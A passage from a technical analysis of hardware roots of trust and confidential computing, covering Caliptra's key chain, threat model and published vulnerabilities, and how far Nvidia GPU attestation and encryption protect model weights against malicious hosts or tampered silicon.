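C₂ = HMAC(C₁, H(first firmware stage) ‖ security state ‖ H(owner's public key))

C₃ = HMAC(C₂, H(runtime firmware))

Field entropy is a random value that the chip's owner can burn into fuses after delivery. The security state includes whether the chip's debug port is locked. The first firmware stage is a short program that starts the runtime firmware, which handles Caliptra's ordinary work. Each secret yields a key pair, and each private key signs the certificate for the next public key.

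| Key | What it adds to the chain | Who or what signs its certificate |
|---|---|---|
| IDevID (initial device identity) | the UDS | the chip's vendor, at the factory |
| LDevID (local device identity) | the owner's field entropy | IDevID |
| First-stage alias key | first firmware stage, security state, owner's key | LDevID |
| Runtime alias key | Caliptra's runtime firmware | first-stage alias key |
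| Leaf key | measurements of the rest of the SoC | runtime alias key |

A verifier starts with the vendor's certificate and works down the table, rejecting the chip at the first measurement it does not accept. The leaf key signs the nonce at the end.

The design limits the damage from a bug in the runtime firmware. An intruder who exploits one can use the runtime alias key to sign anything, including false measurements of the rest of the chip. But the first stage does not pass C₂ to the runtime firmware, and C₂ cannot feasibly be computed from C₃, so the intruder cannot derive the runtime alias key that Caliptra uses after an update. The new key's certificate identifies the new firmware, so a verifier that accepts only that version will reject signatures made with the stolen key.

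Data centres also update firmware without restarting the machine. If a chip starts with version A, moves to a faulty version B and then to a repaired version C, its current measurement shows only C, although B may have done harm while it was running. Caliptra therefore keeps a second register that it extends at every update and clears only at a cold start. Version B could tamper with measurements in ordinary memory, but could not undo the extension that recorded its launch.

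Since version 2.0, Caliptra has signed certificates with both the elliptic-curve scheme ECDSA, on the curve P-384, and the post-quantum scheme ML-DSA-87. A large quantum computer could forge ECDSA signatures. ML-DSA should resist such an attack, but cryptographers have had less time to look for weaknesses in it. If the verifier checks both signatures, a forger would have to break both schemes. The ML-DSA-87 signature adds 4,627 bytes to the 96 bytes of the ECDSA signature. Caliptra's firmware also needs two signatures, one from ECDSA and one from either ML-DSA or an older hash-based scheme.

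The vendor and the chip's owner both sign that firmware. An owner such as a cloud company can burn a hash of its own public key into the fuses, and Caliptra then rejects firmware the owner has not signed. The owner's key is also an input to C₂, so a verifier can identify the chip's owner.

### The case for the same die, and its price

The CHIPS Alliance built Caliptra into the SoC because, it argues, somebody with physical access and reasonable skill can bypass a discrete root of trust, for example with an interposer on the SPI bus. On a machine with Titan, an attacker could attach an interposer to the wires between Titan and the processor. After Titan approved the genuine firmware, the interposer would supply the attacker's code when the processor requested its first instructions. Titan's signed measurement of the flash would be accurate, but the processor would be running different code.

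The same interposer is of little use against Caliptra. It can alter firmware on its way into the chip, but Caliptra checks its own firmware after it arrives, and in subsystem mode it also checks the MCU's, so an altered image fails verification. To get between Caliptra and the rest of the SoC, the attacker would have to open the package and rewire the silicon.

Integration also helps detect a swapped accelerator, because removing the accelerator removes Caliptra's key, whereas Titan's signature would not reveal the swap. Caliptra's small size makes it harder to extract keys from the chip's power consumption, because an attacker has to pick out the signal of a tiny block from the noise of everything around it. The CHIPS Alliance asks for side-channel defences only against extremely well-resourced attackers. It does not claim that integration protects updates and recovery, since somebody with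 physical access can block those wherever the root of trust sits.

The drawback of building Caliptra into the accelerator is that the two share a supply chain. The accelerator's designer usually decides how to place and connect them. A foundry employee who can add a malicious circuit beside the memory controller can add another beside Caliptra's key store. A circuit that leaked the keys would be worse than one that only leaked model weights, because an attacker with the keys could sign a report with any content. Public RTL might make the key store easier to find in the layout, though a foundry could probably find it in any design.

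A discrete chip from another supplier would keep its own signing key out of that employee's reach, and a machine can use both kinds, as Google's do. Caliptra does not lock secrets to a boot state itself, but a TPM on the board can hold a secret and release it only if Caliptra lets the host use a particular leaf key. A discrete OpenTitan chip beside Caliptra would be less independent than it looks, because Caliptra reuses some of OpenTitan's design blocks, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks*, and a fault in one of those blocks could be present in both.

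### What the threat model leaves out

Caliptra's threat model includes attackers who glitch the chip's clock or voltage to make it skip a check, measure its electromagnetic emissions, or heat and cool the package. For the most valuable secrets, such as the UDS, it assumes the attacker already controls all the changeable code on the SoC, including Caliptra's own. It excludes attacks that involve opening the package or stripping layers from the die.

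The CHIPS Alliance also excludes from Caliptra's scope most of the work that turns RTL into a physical chip, including integration of the foundry's own components, physical-design countermeasures, analog circuits, and testing and initialisation after manufacture. Somebody who wanted to add a trojan to a finished design would choose one of these steps. Certification is excluded too. This boundary is sensible because the consortium does not run its members' factories, but it means that a chip can satisfy every requirement in the specification and still contain a circuit that nobody in the project designed.

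The threat model does cover dishonest manufacturing where secrets are concerned. It lists an attack in which the manufacturer plants UDS values, which Caliptra mitigates by encrypting them with a key written into the RTL. That would stop someone who only operates the fuse-programming equipment, but it is a weak barrier to the foundry, which receives the layout containing the key.

A table in the Caliptra specification lists Caliptra's assets, the attacks on each, and the mitigations. The most important row for a suspect accelerator covers the boot measurements that Caliptra gathers, stores and reports. It lists two attacks by an expert. In one, the attacker changes measurements on their way to Caliptra, and in the other, the "SoC sends manipulated measurements to Caliptra". The mitigation for this row is blank in revision 2.1, although every other row has at least one.

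The blank may be an oversight, since the document is a draft with several notes marked "FIXME", but it is hard to see what could fill it. In passive mode, Caliptra receives a 48-byte hash and nothing to compare it with. If a bug in the accelerator's ROM or a trojan makes that hash false, Caliptra will still put it into a valid certificate.

Subsystem mode reduces the number of hashes that Caliptra has to take on trust, but Caliptra still depends on the SoC. It reads firmware through the chip's internal bus and memories, so a trojan in either could supply clean bytes to Caliptra and different ones to the processor that runs the firmware. A trojan in the chip maker's release logic could also start an image that Caliptra had rejected.

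Other inputs have the same weakness. The SoC signals to Caliptra whether the debug port is locked, and Caliptra records this state in the first-stage certificate. An altered SoC could open the port while still signaling that it is locked. The SoC's bus also identifies which block is sending a command, and Caliptra uses that identity to determine what the sender may do. The chip maker supplies the physical noise source for Caliptra's random numbers.

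*CVE-2026-11835*, from Croatia's CERT.hr, describes a 2026 bug that shows a valid Caliptra report can be wrong even without a trojan. During an update in subsystem mode, Caliptra's ROM verified an image in shared memory and then loaded it, without checking that the image was in the memory area reserved for it. Compromised MCU firmware could direct the ROM to memory that the MCU could write to, then change the image between verification and loading. Caliptra then ran the altered firmware but still reported the hash of the original. The attack works only if an intruder already controls the MCU and the chip's memory protection doesn't prevent the change. The bug affects ROM versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1.

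### Secrets stolen before delivery

Anyone who knows a chip's UDS can compute C₀ and impersonate the chip. In passive mode, the vendor's production line programs the seed into the fuses, so somebody on that line might copy it. In subsystem mode, the seed can come from the chip's own random number generator, an outside device, or a combination of the two. The combination is safest because a thief would need both values.

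Encrypting the seed adds little if every chip of a model has the same key. The CHIPS Alliance expects any key shared by many chips to lose its value within a number of quarters, because an attacker can extract it by destroying one chip, which nobody will miss. It prefers a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that turns tiny random differences between chips into a key for each one.

With version 1.0, someone between the chip and the vendor's signing system could also submit their own public key and receive a valid certificate for it. Version 2.0 protects the integrity of the certificate request.

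Field entropy limits the damage if the secret leaks anyway. When a new chip arrives, the owner burns a fresh random value into one of two 16-byte fuse slots. The chip should mix the owner's value with output from its own random number generator, so that neither alone determines the result. After a restart, C₁ and the LDevID depend on the field entropy. The owner registers the new LDevID and then accepts only reports that chain back to it. A thief who copied the UDS at the factory can still compute C₀, but can't compute C₁ without the field entropy, so the owner will reject reports the thief signs with keys derived from C₀ alone.

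This protection has several gaps.

- It fails if the thief is already on the owner's network when the chip arrives. The IDevID signs the certificate for the LDevID, and the thief can use the stolen UDS to produce a valid certificate for a forged one. The CHIPS Alliance therefore tells owners to make the arrival procedure secure by other means.
- It does not help if somebody copies the fuses later, for instance while the chip is away for repair.
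- Many owners may never use it. An unprogrammed slot contains a known value, so the thief can compute C₁ as easily as C₀.
- A second-hand buyer may find both slots full. The chip's identity still works, but the buyer cannot renew it.
- The LDevID certificate has no revocation service of its own. The owner has to keep a list of acceptable LDevIDs or revoke a certificate further up the chain.

Field entropy protects well against a thief who copied a secret before delivery and now works remotely, but a hardware trojan defeats it completely. The fuses are on the suspect die, so a malicious circuit can read the new value as soon as the owner programs it.

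CHIPS Alliance members are working on a way to renew a chip's certificates repeatedly without using up fuses. Microsoft engineers were due to present it in October 2026. The method would help second-hand buyers, but the new identities would still come from secrets inside the same chip.

### Which chips contain Caliptra

Caliptra is in production, but server management chips that use it are easier to name than GPUs that do. PUFsecurity (2026), a supplier of security circuits, reports that its technology is in Caliptra products from ASPEED, a leading maker of these management chips, as well as in some networking chips and in security systems from several unnamed memory makers. Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its platform-security chips. EE World's *Side-channel protection meets open-source silicon trust* reports that the chip design company Rambus sells a security block that works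 beside an unmodified Caliptra core. It also notes that an open specification alone does not get a chip certified or into production.

None of these suppliers names a CPU, GPU or AI accelerator on sale with Caliptra inside. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted that the block would go into every data-centre chip from Microsoft, Google, AMD and Nvidia. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026), written partly by people who work on the project, states that Caliptra now ships in production but names no products. Google's public security documents describe Caliptra as part of its defence against interposers, so at least some processors in Google's data centres probably have it.

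Nvidia's use of Caliptra is the least clear. The company co-founded the project, its engineers contributed to the specification, and it receives credit for finding one of Caliptra's vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that Nvidia is interested in Caliptra, but not that its products include it. Unless Nvidia identifies a GPU with Caliptra, a customer should assume that the GPU's report comes from Nvidia's own on-die security processors.

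The specification prescribes certificate names such as "Caliptra 1.0 IDevID", so a buyer could check a chip's certificates to see what the vendor claims to have built. But the names would not prove that the vendor used the published RTL without changes.

Most Caliptra chips now in service probably use version 1.x, because a large chip usually takes years to go from RTL to volume production and the 2.1 RTL is little more than a year old. The flaws that researchers published in 2026 are mostly in 2.x, so chip makers may still be able to correct some of them before manufacture.

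### One design, and flaws in common

Caliptra saves a lot of repeated work. A cloud company that buys from four chip makers would otherwise have to assess four proprietary roots of trust and write a verifier for each. With a common design, one careful audit helps every buyer, and competing companies have a reason to read one another's code. The CHIPS Alliance presentation lists audits of the RTL, ROM and firmware under OCP S.A.F.E., a programme of independent security reviews, but not their findings. PUFsecurity's circuits passed a separate S.A.F.E. assessment of their resistance to physical attack in 2026, but that result does not extend to a whole chip that uses them.

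The project also numbers and publishes its own vulnerabilities. MacDonald and colleagues reviewed all 295 changes to Caliptra's core firmware between the 2.1.0 release in March 2026 and late October, and identified fixes for 34 security bugs already in that release. Five of the bugs have CVE numbers, which identify entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Maintainers fixed another 22 without one, and the other seven fixes improved defences such as erasing secrets after use.

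Caliptra's firmware is written in Rust, which prevents many memory errors, and nearly half of the 34 bugs are failures to check permissions, signatures or timing. OSV's *CVE-2026-5818*, an entry in an open vulnerability database, describes an incorrect check of a function's result that let an MCU firmware update bypass Caliptra's verification. The bug has a severity of 7.2 out of 10. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026) lists firmware versions 2.0.2 and 2.1.1 as unaffected. OSV's *CVE-2026-7328* describes another bug, which let a privileged attacker on the SoC crash Caliptra's services with commands that contained unchecked addresses.

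CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-11836* describes a flaw in how the debug port is unlocked. A vendor's engineers can unlock the port of one chip by presenting a signed token for it, but Caliptra also accepted tokens issued for other chips under the same signing authority. The attacker needs access to the vendor's signing service, so the practical danger is limited. However, the bug is in the ROM of both the 2.0 and 2.1 lines, so a firmware update cannot remove it. If several vendors had put the same ROM into their chips, all of them would have the bug.

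The paper mainly describes a tool that uses AI agents to search root-of-trust code for bugs. One agent reads each source file, another tries to refute the reported bugs, and a third writes a test that triggers each remaining bug in the project's own simulator. Caliptra's maintainers confirmed 46 of the tool's reports as new security bugs, 37 in the runtime firmware and nine in the MCU's ROM and communication code.

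There are fewer than 46 separate bugs, because the 37 come from repeated scans that sometimes found the same one. The definition of a security bug is also broad, and includes missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with physical access. When two maintainers labelled the same 56 reports, they disagreed on about half, mainly because one put more weight on whether an attacker could exploit the flaw directly. The details are being withheld until the projects fix the bugs, so outsiders cannot yet judge how severe the bugs are.

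Even so, the experiment suggests that more bugs remain. Of the 34 known bugs, the tool found 10 with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash model and 17, or half, with Gemini 4 Argon. With the weaker model, it found the ROM flaw that makes Caliptra report the wrong hash, but its reviewing agent then dismissed the finding. Attackers have the same source code and can also afford to scan the runtime firmware, which cost between about $8 and $180 depending on the model.

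The evidence on the RTL is thinner. Caspia Technologies, an outside company, could run its analysis software on Caliptra's RTL only because the RTL is public. It reported 10 critical items and more than 50 high-priority ones. The only type of problem it described in any detail was that some control circuits represent their states with bit patterns so similar that a glitch could move the circuit from an ordinary state to a protected one. Caspia was advertising the software, and a warning from an analysis program is not a working attack, so the findings are best treated as places to examine.

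A common flaw could matter more in future because Caliptra's responsibilities are growing. Engineers at Marvell and Altera have proposed making it the only certified source of encryption keys for all of an SoC's hardware blocks, including those that protect memory, network traffic and the links between chips. This would replace separate arrangements with one that experts can examine closely, but a serious flaw in Caliptra could then expose the data on all those connections as well as the chip's attestation reports.

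## Nvidia's GPU confidential computing: what the GPU's own report covers

The signed report a customer gets from an Nvidia GPU presumably comes from Nvidia's own security processors. These are part of Nvidia's confidential computing system, which began with the Hopper generation of GPUs, including the H100, and continues in Blackwell and Rubin.

Confidential computing on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs requires a CPU that can run a confidential virtual machine, a type of TEE, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. The customer's program starts inside that virtual machine, and a driver there sends data and commands to the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-in cards. Someone with access to the server can intercept or alter PCIe traffic, so the design has to protect all of it.

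Nvidia's white paper on the system, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), omits most of the internals. A team from IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed many of them in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen et al., 2025) and presented a revised version, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026), at the MLSys conference. Because the GPU's firmware is closed, the team added logging to Nvidia's open-source drivers, loaded modified libraries to observe the closed software, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents. Their server had eight H100s and two AMD processors, and they assigned one GPU at a time to a virtual machine.

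### The security processors and the boot chain

The H100 divides its security work among several small processors on the GPU. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor (GSP). The GSP manages the GPU and sets up encryption keys with the driver. SEC2, which Nvidia designed for confidential computing, decrypts and verifies incoming data and commands, and wipes the GPU's memory. Copy engines, which have their own encryption circuits, move data in and out.

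It is unclear which processor signs the attestation report. According to a 2023 Nvidia talk, the FSP signs it, but according to Nvidia's patents, SEC2 does. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is right if the attacker controls only the server, but a buyer who suspects the chip itself would need to know which circuit to examine.

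An Nvidia engineer described the boot order on the company's developer forum. On some boards, a separate Microchip controller, the CEC1736, comes first. Both it and the FSP's boot ROM check the FSP's firmware. Startup then continues in four steps.

1. The driver puts the GSP's firmware in unprotected system memory, and sends the FSP its address, hash, public key and signature.
2. The FSP copies the first part of the firmware, verifies its signature and lets it run.
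3. That first part loads the main GSP firmware into the GPU's memory, verifies it and starts it.
4. The GSP starts SEC2, by a process that outsiders cannot observe.

A hostile operator can change the file in step 1, but the FSP checks its own copy, so later changes to the original have no effect. The Caliptra bug from 2026 allowed that kind of late change. Nvidia ships the GSP's firmware with the driver, which makes it easy to update. Driver code suggests that on Blackwell, SEC2, rather than the FSP, can start the GSP.

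The Microchip controller is a discrete root of trust from another company, much like Titan. It can help keep tampered firmware off the GPU, but the GPU's own key signs the report that the customer checks.

### The encrypted session and the protected memory

Before any customer data moves, the driver and the GSP set up a session using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices. The session includes a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets them agree on a secret even if somebody reads all their messages. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from that secret. Six protect traffic with the GSP, six protect traffic with SEC2, and 32 belong to the eight copy engines that software can address. Each copy engine has four keys, one per direction for ordinary programs and one per direction for the operating system's kernel.

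The cipher is AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, which encrypts a message and also produces a tag that reveals tampering. It takes a third input besides the key and the message, a 96-bit number called the initialization vector (IV), which must never repeat under the same key. If K is the key, mₙ the nth message, cₙ its encrypted form and tₙ its tag, then:

(cₙ, tₙ) = AES-GCM(K, IVₙ, mₙ)

IVₙ₊₁ = IVₙ + 1

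The receiver keeps its own count of messages. If an attacker records the fifth message and sends it again when the receiver expects the ninth, the receiver uses IV₉, the tag does not match, and decryption fails.

In confidential mode, the GPU sets aside most of its memory, for example 90%, as the Compute Protected Region. A firewall on the GPU blocks the host server from reading that region and most of the GPU's control registers. To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read the whole 16-megabyte register space four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value and 80.25% returned an error. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned non-zero values. The team asked Nvidia what those locations do and why the host needs them.

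Because of the firewall, data must also pass through a staging buffer, which Nvidia calls a bounce buffer, in system memory that both the virtual machine and the GPU can reach. To load a model, software in the virtual machine encrypts the weights and puts them in this buffer. A copy engine on the GPU then fetches them over PCIe, checks their authentication tag, decrypts them and writes them to the protected region. Results return by the same route in reverse. The host can read the buffer but should find only encrypted data there.

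Other rules protect the data once it arrives. Once a compute engine has used the protected region, the GPU stops it from reaching any other memory, so a program cannot copy unencrypted weights to unprotected memory. The GPU also disables its debug port and performance counters, and gives the server's management controller only basic health information. Before the GPU goes to another customer, SEC2 can delete the session keys and wipe the memory. The GPU's own circuits and firmware enforce all these rules, so they are only as reliable as the chip.

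### Attestation, step by step

Nvidia burns a device identity key into each GPU's fuses during manufacturing. When the GPU boots, it combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a separate attestation key, much as Caliptra does. Five certificates connect that key to Nvidia.

| Certificate | Key that signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nvidia's root key | the verifier's own copy |
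| Model | Nvidia's root key | the GPU driver |
| Provisioner | Nvidia's model key | the GPU driver |
| Device identity | Nvidia's provisioner key | the GPU |
| Attestation | the GPU's device identity key | the GPU |

The driver supplies a root certificate too, but the verifier discards it because an attacker who controlled the driver could replace it with a fake. Gu and colleagues traced the rest of the procedure in Nvidia's open-source verifier, which can run inside the confidential virtual machine.

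1. The verifier checks the signatures up to the root and asks an online Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
2. It requests the attestation report from the GPU and checks the signature with the key in the attestation certificate.
3. It reads the driver and boot firmware versions from a block of metadata in the report.
4. It downloads Nvidia's reference values for those versions. They come in files called Reference Integrity Manifests, which have their own signatures and certificates.
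5. It compares the measurements in the report with the reference values. The report has 64 records, each with a format code, a size and the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting.
6. If any record has a value that the manifests do not allow, the verifier rejects the GPU. If all of them pass, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state, and only then will it run programs.

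These checks are good at catching a dishonest operator, including one who has left the GPU's protections off. They cannot by themselves prove that the report came from the GPU doing the customer's work, a weakness that the TEE.fail attack exploited in 2025.

### One company behind every check

Nvidia designs the chip, gives it an identity key and signs the certificate for that key. It also runs the revocation service, publishes the reference values and writes the verifier. A customer can even have Nvidia compare the GPU's evidence with the reference values. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a setup in which the customer's attestation service can send the evidence to a remote Nvidia service for checking. If the evidence passes, a key server releases the model's decryption key.

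This arrangement makes sense if the customer distrusts only the cloud provider. Nvidia knows which firmware it published and has little to gain from lying about it. The customer can also run the verifier locally, keep its own list of acceptable versions, and refuse firmware that Nvidia still allows. None of this helps against an altered chip, because the customer's only reference for the hardware comes from Nvidia.

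A GPU could also be compromised without Nvidia's knowledge. An outside foundry makes Nvidia's silicon, and if the foundry secretly added a trojan, Nvidia's normal factory process would still give the chip a genuine certificate, and its measurements would still match the expected values.

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that a server's operator has so far only assumed that the hardware vendors "did the right thing", and that attestation confirms it. This suggests a stronger guarantee than attestation provides, because the keys and measuring circuits came from those vendors, so the test already assumes that the hardware is trustworthy.

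Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by a security company and an AI developer, is more explicit about this assumption. It says the service provider must guarantee that the root of trust is uncompromised and measures and signs correctly. The other parties rely on this promise in addition to what they can check for themselves.

### What the experiments found

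Gu and colleagues also tested whether a hostile host could read or change what passes between the virtual machine and the GPU. They found six paths, several of which Nvidia had adapted from older software that trusted the host.

| Path | What a hostile host could learn or change |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | It could read and change the queue pointers and headers, but not the encrypted commands. |
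| Memory transfers through the GSP | It could estimate the size of a transfer from how long it takes. |
| Reports of memory faults | It could see when the GPU logs a new fault. |
| Automatic movement of data between CPU and GPU memory | It could read and change SEC2's queue pointers and completion signals. |
| Memory wiping | It could read the commands and change the completion signals. |
| Customers' programs and data | Unknown, because Nvidia's software for this path is closed. |

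The driver encrypts each GSP command but leaves the surrounding bookkeeping data unencrypted in shared memory. A table of 129 addresses gives the location of everything in the queues, and its first entry is the table's own address. A hostile host can therefore scan memory one 4,096-byte page at a time until it finds one that starts with that page's own address. It can then follow the queues, see when commands arrive, and sometimes infer a command's type from its length. By changing the pointers, it might also make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, although it cannot forge a new one.

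For the timing test, the team recorded all 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GSP over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because the fixed overhead of a request dominated, while transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. The team recommended making all requests take the same time or adding random delays.

SEC2 verifies signatures on its commands, so redirecting its queue to malicious commands should fail. In 2025, Gu and colleagues classed the attack as denial of service, which lies outside Nvidia's threat model, but in the 2026 version of their paper they count it as a leak and a partial loss of integrity. SEC2 also cannot encrypt data, only decrypt it, so its signal that it has finished wiping memory returns to the driver without protection.

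None of these experiments recovered model weights or prompts. But most of that data travels over the path in the table's last row. The team could see which keys Nvidia's software requested, and they give a plausible explanation of how it uses them, which they label as speculation. Customers therefore have to rely largely on Nvidia's word that their weights and prompts are protected.

The team reported all its findings to Nvidia. Neither version of the study describes a fix for the exposed bookkeeping, although Nvidia has changed related parts of the system. Newer drivers sign memory-wiping commands with a dedicated key instead of reusing a more general one. They also create a key that could encrypt those commands, but the team found it unused. Nvidia has also added support for several GPUs in one confidential virtual machine.

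All six tests assume an honest GPU and a hostile host. Fixing every flaw would make the path between the virtual machine and the GPU safer, but the GPU would still decrypt the data it received.

### The threats that Nvidia counts

Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the system should withstand software attacks, basic physical attacks such as tapping the PCIe connection, attacks on the cryptography, and attempts to bring back old software or replay old data. They exclude sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. They don't include malicious silicon in either list.

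Excluding sophisticated physical attacks affects how Nvidia protects the GPU's memory. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia guards the H100's memory with access controls such as the firewall and does not encrypt it while the GPU is running. The memory chips sit in the same package as the GPU die, so an attacker who wanted to tap the wires between them would have to open the package, probably destroying it. CPUs usually keep their memory on separate modules that are much easier to reach, so a CPU with TDX or SEV encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory. Nvidia's reference architecture refers to "memory-encrypted AI workloads" on its GPUs, but with the H100, only memory on the CPU's side is encrypted.

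The reasoning holds against a thief who has a finished GPU, but not against a circuit added before the package was closed. For example, a packaging company that placed an extra die beside the memory could read unencrypted weights from the wires. Encrypting the memory would stop that die, but not a trojan in the compute cores, which need unencrypted data to do arithmetic.

### What still restrains a malicious GPU

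Nvidia does consider a malicious GPU in one context. In a passage on availability, Nertney and Mandakolathur explain how the server's CPU prevents such a GPU from accessing memory it should not.

Devices such as GPUs read and write system memory directly. A part of the CPU called the IOMMU checks each request against a list of permitted addresses. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor (the operator's software that runs the virtual machines) controls this list. TDX and SEV-SNP (the newest version of AMD's technology, which Nvidia recommends) also restrict the device to pages that the virtual machine has marked as shared, and the hypervisor cannot remove this restriction.

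Suppose a company runs a chatbot in a confidential virtual machine attached to a malicious GPU. The virtual machine's private memory might hold the password to a customer database, the key to an encrypted disk and the program that checks users' permissions. The GPU can't read any of these unless the virtual machine sends them to it. The CPU, made by Intel or AMD, enforces this limit, so an attacker who had compromised only Nvidia's supply chain could not bypass it.

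The CPU limits where the GPU can write but does not inspect what it writes, so the limit does not protect the data the GPU works with, including the model's weights, the users' prompts and the model's answers. An honest GPU encrypts data before sending it to a staging buffer, which the host can read by design, but a malicious GPU could write the weights there unencrypted. A PCIe 5.0 connection carries roughly 64 gigabytes a second in each direction. At that speed, an H100 could copy out all 80 gigabytes of its memory in little more than a second.

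The attacker would need an accomplice on the host, such as an intruder or a dishonest administrator, to collect the data. A malicious GPU could also return wrong answers, or send the driver a malformed reply designed to trigger a bug and take over the virtual machine. A well-designed driver would treat every reply as potentially malicious, even after it has passed decryption.

### Direct access to private memory

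Staging buffers are slow because software has to encrypt and copy data on its way to the GPU. They also caused several of the leaks above, since developers had to decide what to protect on each path separately. The industry's replacement is the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), which lets a device into the virtual machine's trusted environment. It works with Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), a PCIe feature that encrypts all traffic on the link in hardware.

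Gu and colleagues outline how a virtual machine admits a device. A trusted component on the CPU side authenticates the GPU over SPDM, checks its identity and measurements, and passes the evidence to the virtual machine. If the virtual machine accepts the evidence, the GPU can read and write private memory directly. The IOMMU still checks each request, and a bit in each PCIe packet marks the traffic as trusted. Intel's version is called TDX Connect and AMD's is called SEV-TIO. With TDX Connect, the customer must include the GPU in the virtual machine's trusted computing base, the set of components whose failure can break its security.

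| | Staging buffers | Direct access with TDISP and IDE |
|---|---|---|
| What encrypts PCIe traffic | the driver and the GPU's engines, path by path | the link hardware, for all traffic |
| What somebody tapping PCIe can learn | some headers and pointers, sizes and timing | mainly the amount and timing of traffic |
| What a malicious GPU can read | whatever the virtual machine sends it | also any private memory that the CPU opens to it |
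| What a malicious GPU can change | its results and the shared pages | also any private memory that the CPU opens to it |

Giving the GPU direct access to the virtual machine's private memory would better protect the chatbot company from the cloud provider, but it would also let a malicious GPU do more damage. The GPU could search that memory for the database password or the disk key. It could also alter the code that checks permissions and take control of the virtual machine, rather than just steal the data it was given. The attestation report would therefore matter much more, because it is the virtual machine's main evidence for admitting the GPU. The report covers firmware and settings, so it is weak evidence if the buyer doubts the silicon.

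Even with direct access, the IOMMU keeps the GPU out of other customers' virtual machines. Opening only the buffers the GPU needs would also keep passwords and program code out of its reach. This would preserve much of the protection that staging buffers give, but would require managing the permissions carefully.

Deployment has lagged behind the specifications. The white paper describes direct access on Blackwell GPUs as available with a suitable CPU, firmware and driver in one place, and as a future option in another. According to Gu and colleagues, Hopper and Blackwell still supported only staging buffers as of Nvidia driver version 590. Linux gained its first support for encrypted PCIe links and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026, and developers planned to add the rest later.

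### Encrypted links between GPUs

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between its own chips. On Hopper, a confidential virtual machine can use eight GPUs only as a complete set, and their NVLink traffic is unencrypted for speed. Blackwell GPUs encrypt it.

Encrypting the traffic between GPUs protects it from somebody who taps the link or tampers with a switch, but not from a malicious GPU, because every GPU needs the keys to read what the others send it. Gu and colleagues expect each pair of GPUs to share keys. The sender would encrypt data into an unprotected part of its memory, and the receiver would copy it and decrypt it into its own protected region. A malicious receiver would get the decrypted data just by following the protocol.

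How much a malicious GPU gets depends on how the customer divides the model. If eight GPUs each hold an eighth of the weights, one malicious GPU has its own eighth and the intermediate results that the others send it. It cannot simply read the others' protected memory. But a trojan that a foundry added to the design would probably be in every GPU of that type, so the eight together would hold all the weights and intermediate results.

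### Gaps that the SL5 task force found

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assess current accelerators in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to resist top-priority operations by the most capable states. They find that Blackwell still depends on a CPU's TEE to isolate memory and verify code, when the accelerator should control both itself. They also object that commercial threat models leave out physical attacks, and that nothing prevents an attacker from combining approved operations into a sequence that leaks data. The draft calls for tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, including in the compute cores, and for accelerators that authenticate one another without relying on the host. They warn that anyone able to modify a chip during manufacturing could install a backdoor that bypasses every other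 protection. The draft therefore calls for chip makers to use anti-tamper technology throughout design, manufacture and integration, and for buyers to inspect critical hardware with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. It leaves the choice of anti-tamper mechanisms to each organisation's risk assessment.

One of these recommendations conflicts with the needs of a buyer who suspects the accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues see promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators that removes the CPU from the trusted computing base. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, and its firmware checks that tasks run in an approved order. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a similar arrangement, in which the CPU passes along encrypted data that only the accelerator can decrypt. Such a design protects the weights from a compromised CPU.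 But if the accelerator is malicious, no other component can limit the damage to the weights, and the check on task order runs on the suspect chip.

Other alternatives to Nvidia's system began as research. Graviton (2018) proposed changes to the GPU's command processor, but its designers could evaluate them only by emulation because Nvidia's hardware is closed. HIX (2019) changed the connection between CPU and GPU, but did not protect against hardware attacks on PCIe or GPU memory. Researchers have been freer to alter other accelerators, and have built confidential computing into designs for Graphcore's IPU and for neural processing units. These projects mainly aimed to protect data from the host, and they too trust the accelerator.

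### Rubin extends the boundary to a rack

Nvidia's third generation of confidential computing comes with Rubin. Nvidia says its main system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is in full production. The system joins 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 of Nvidia's Vera CPUs in one rack. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia treats the rack as a single security domain and encrypts all the connections between the chips. Nvidia says the system runs at up to 98% of the performance of an unprotected one. It also offers a "bare-metal" option, in which an AI company controls dedicated machines and keeps the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary. Apple plans to use Nvidia's confidential computing to expand its Private Cloud Compute service.

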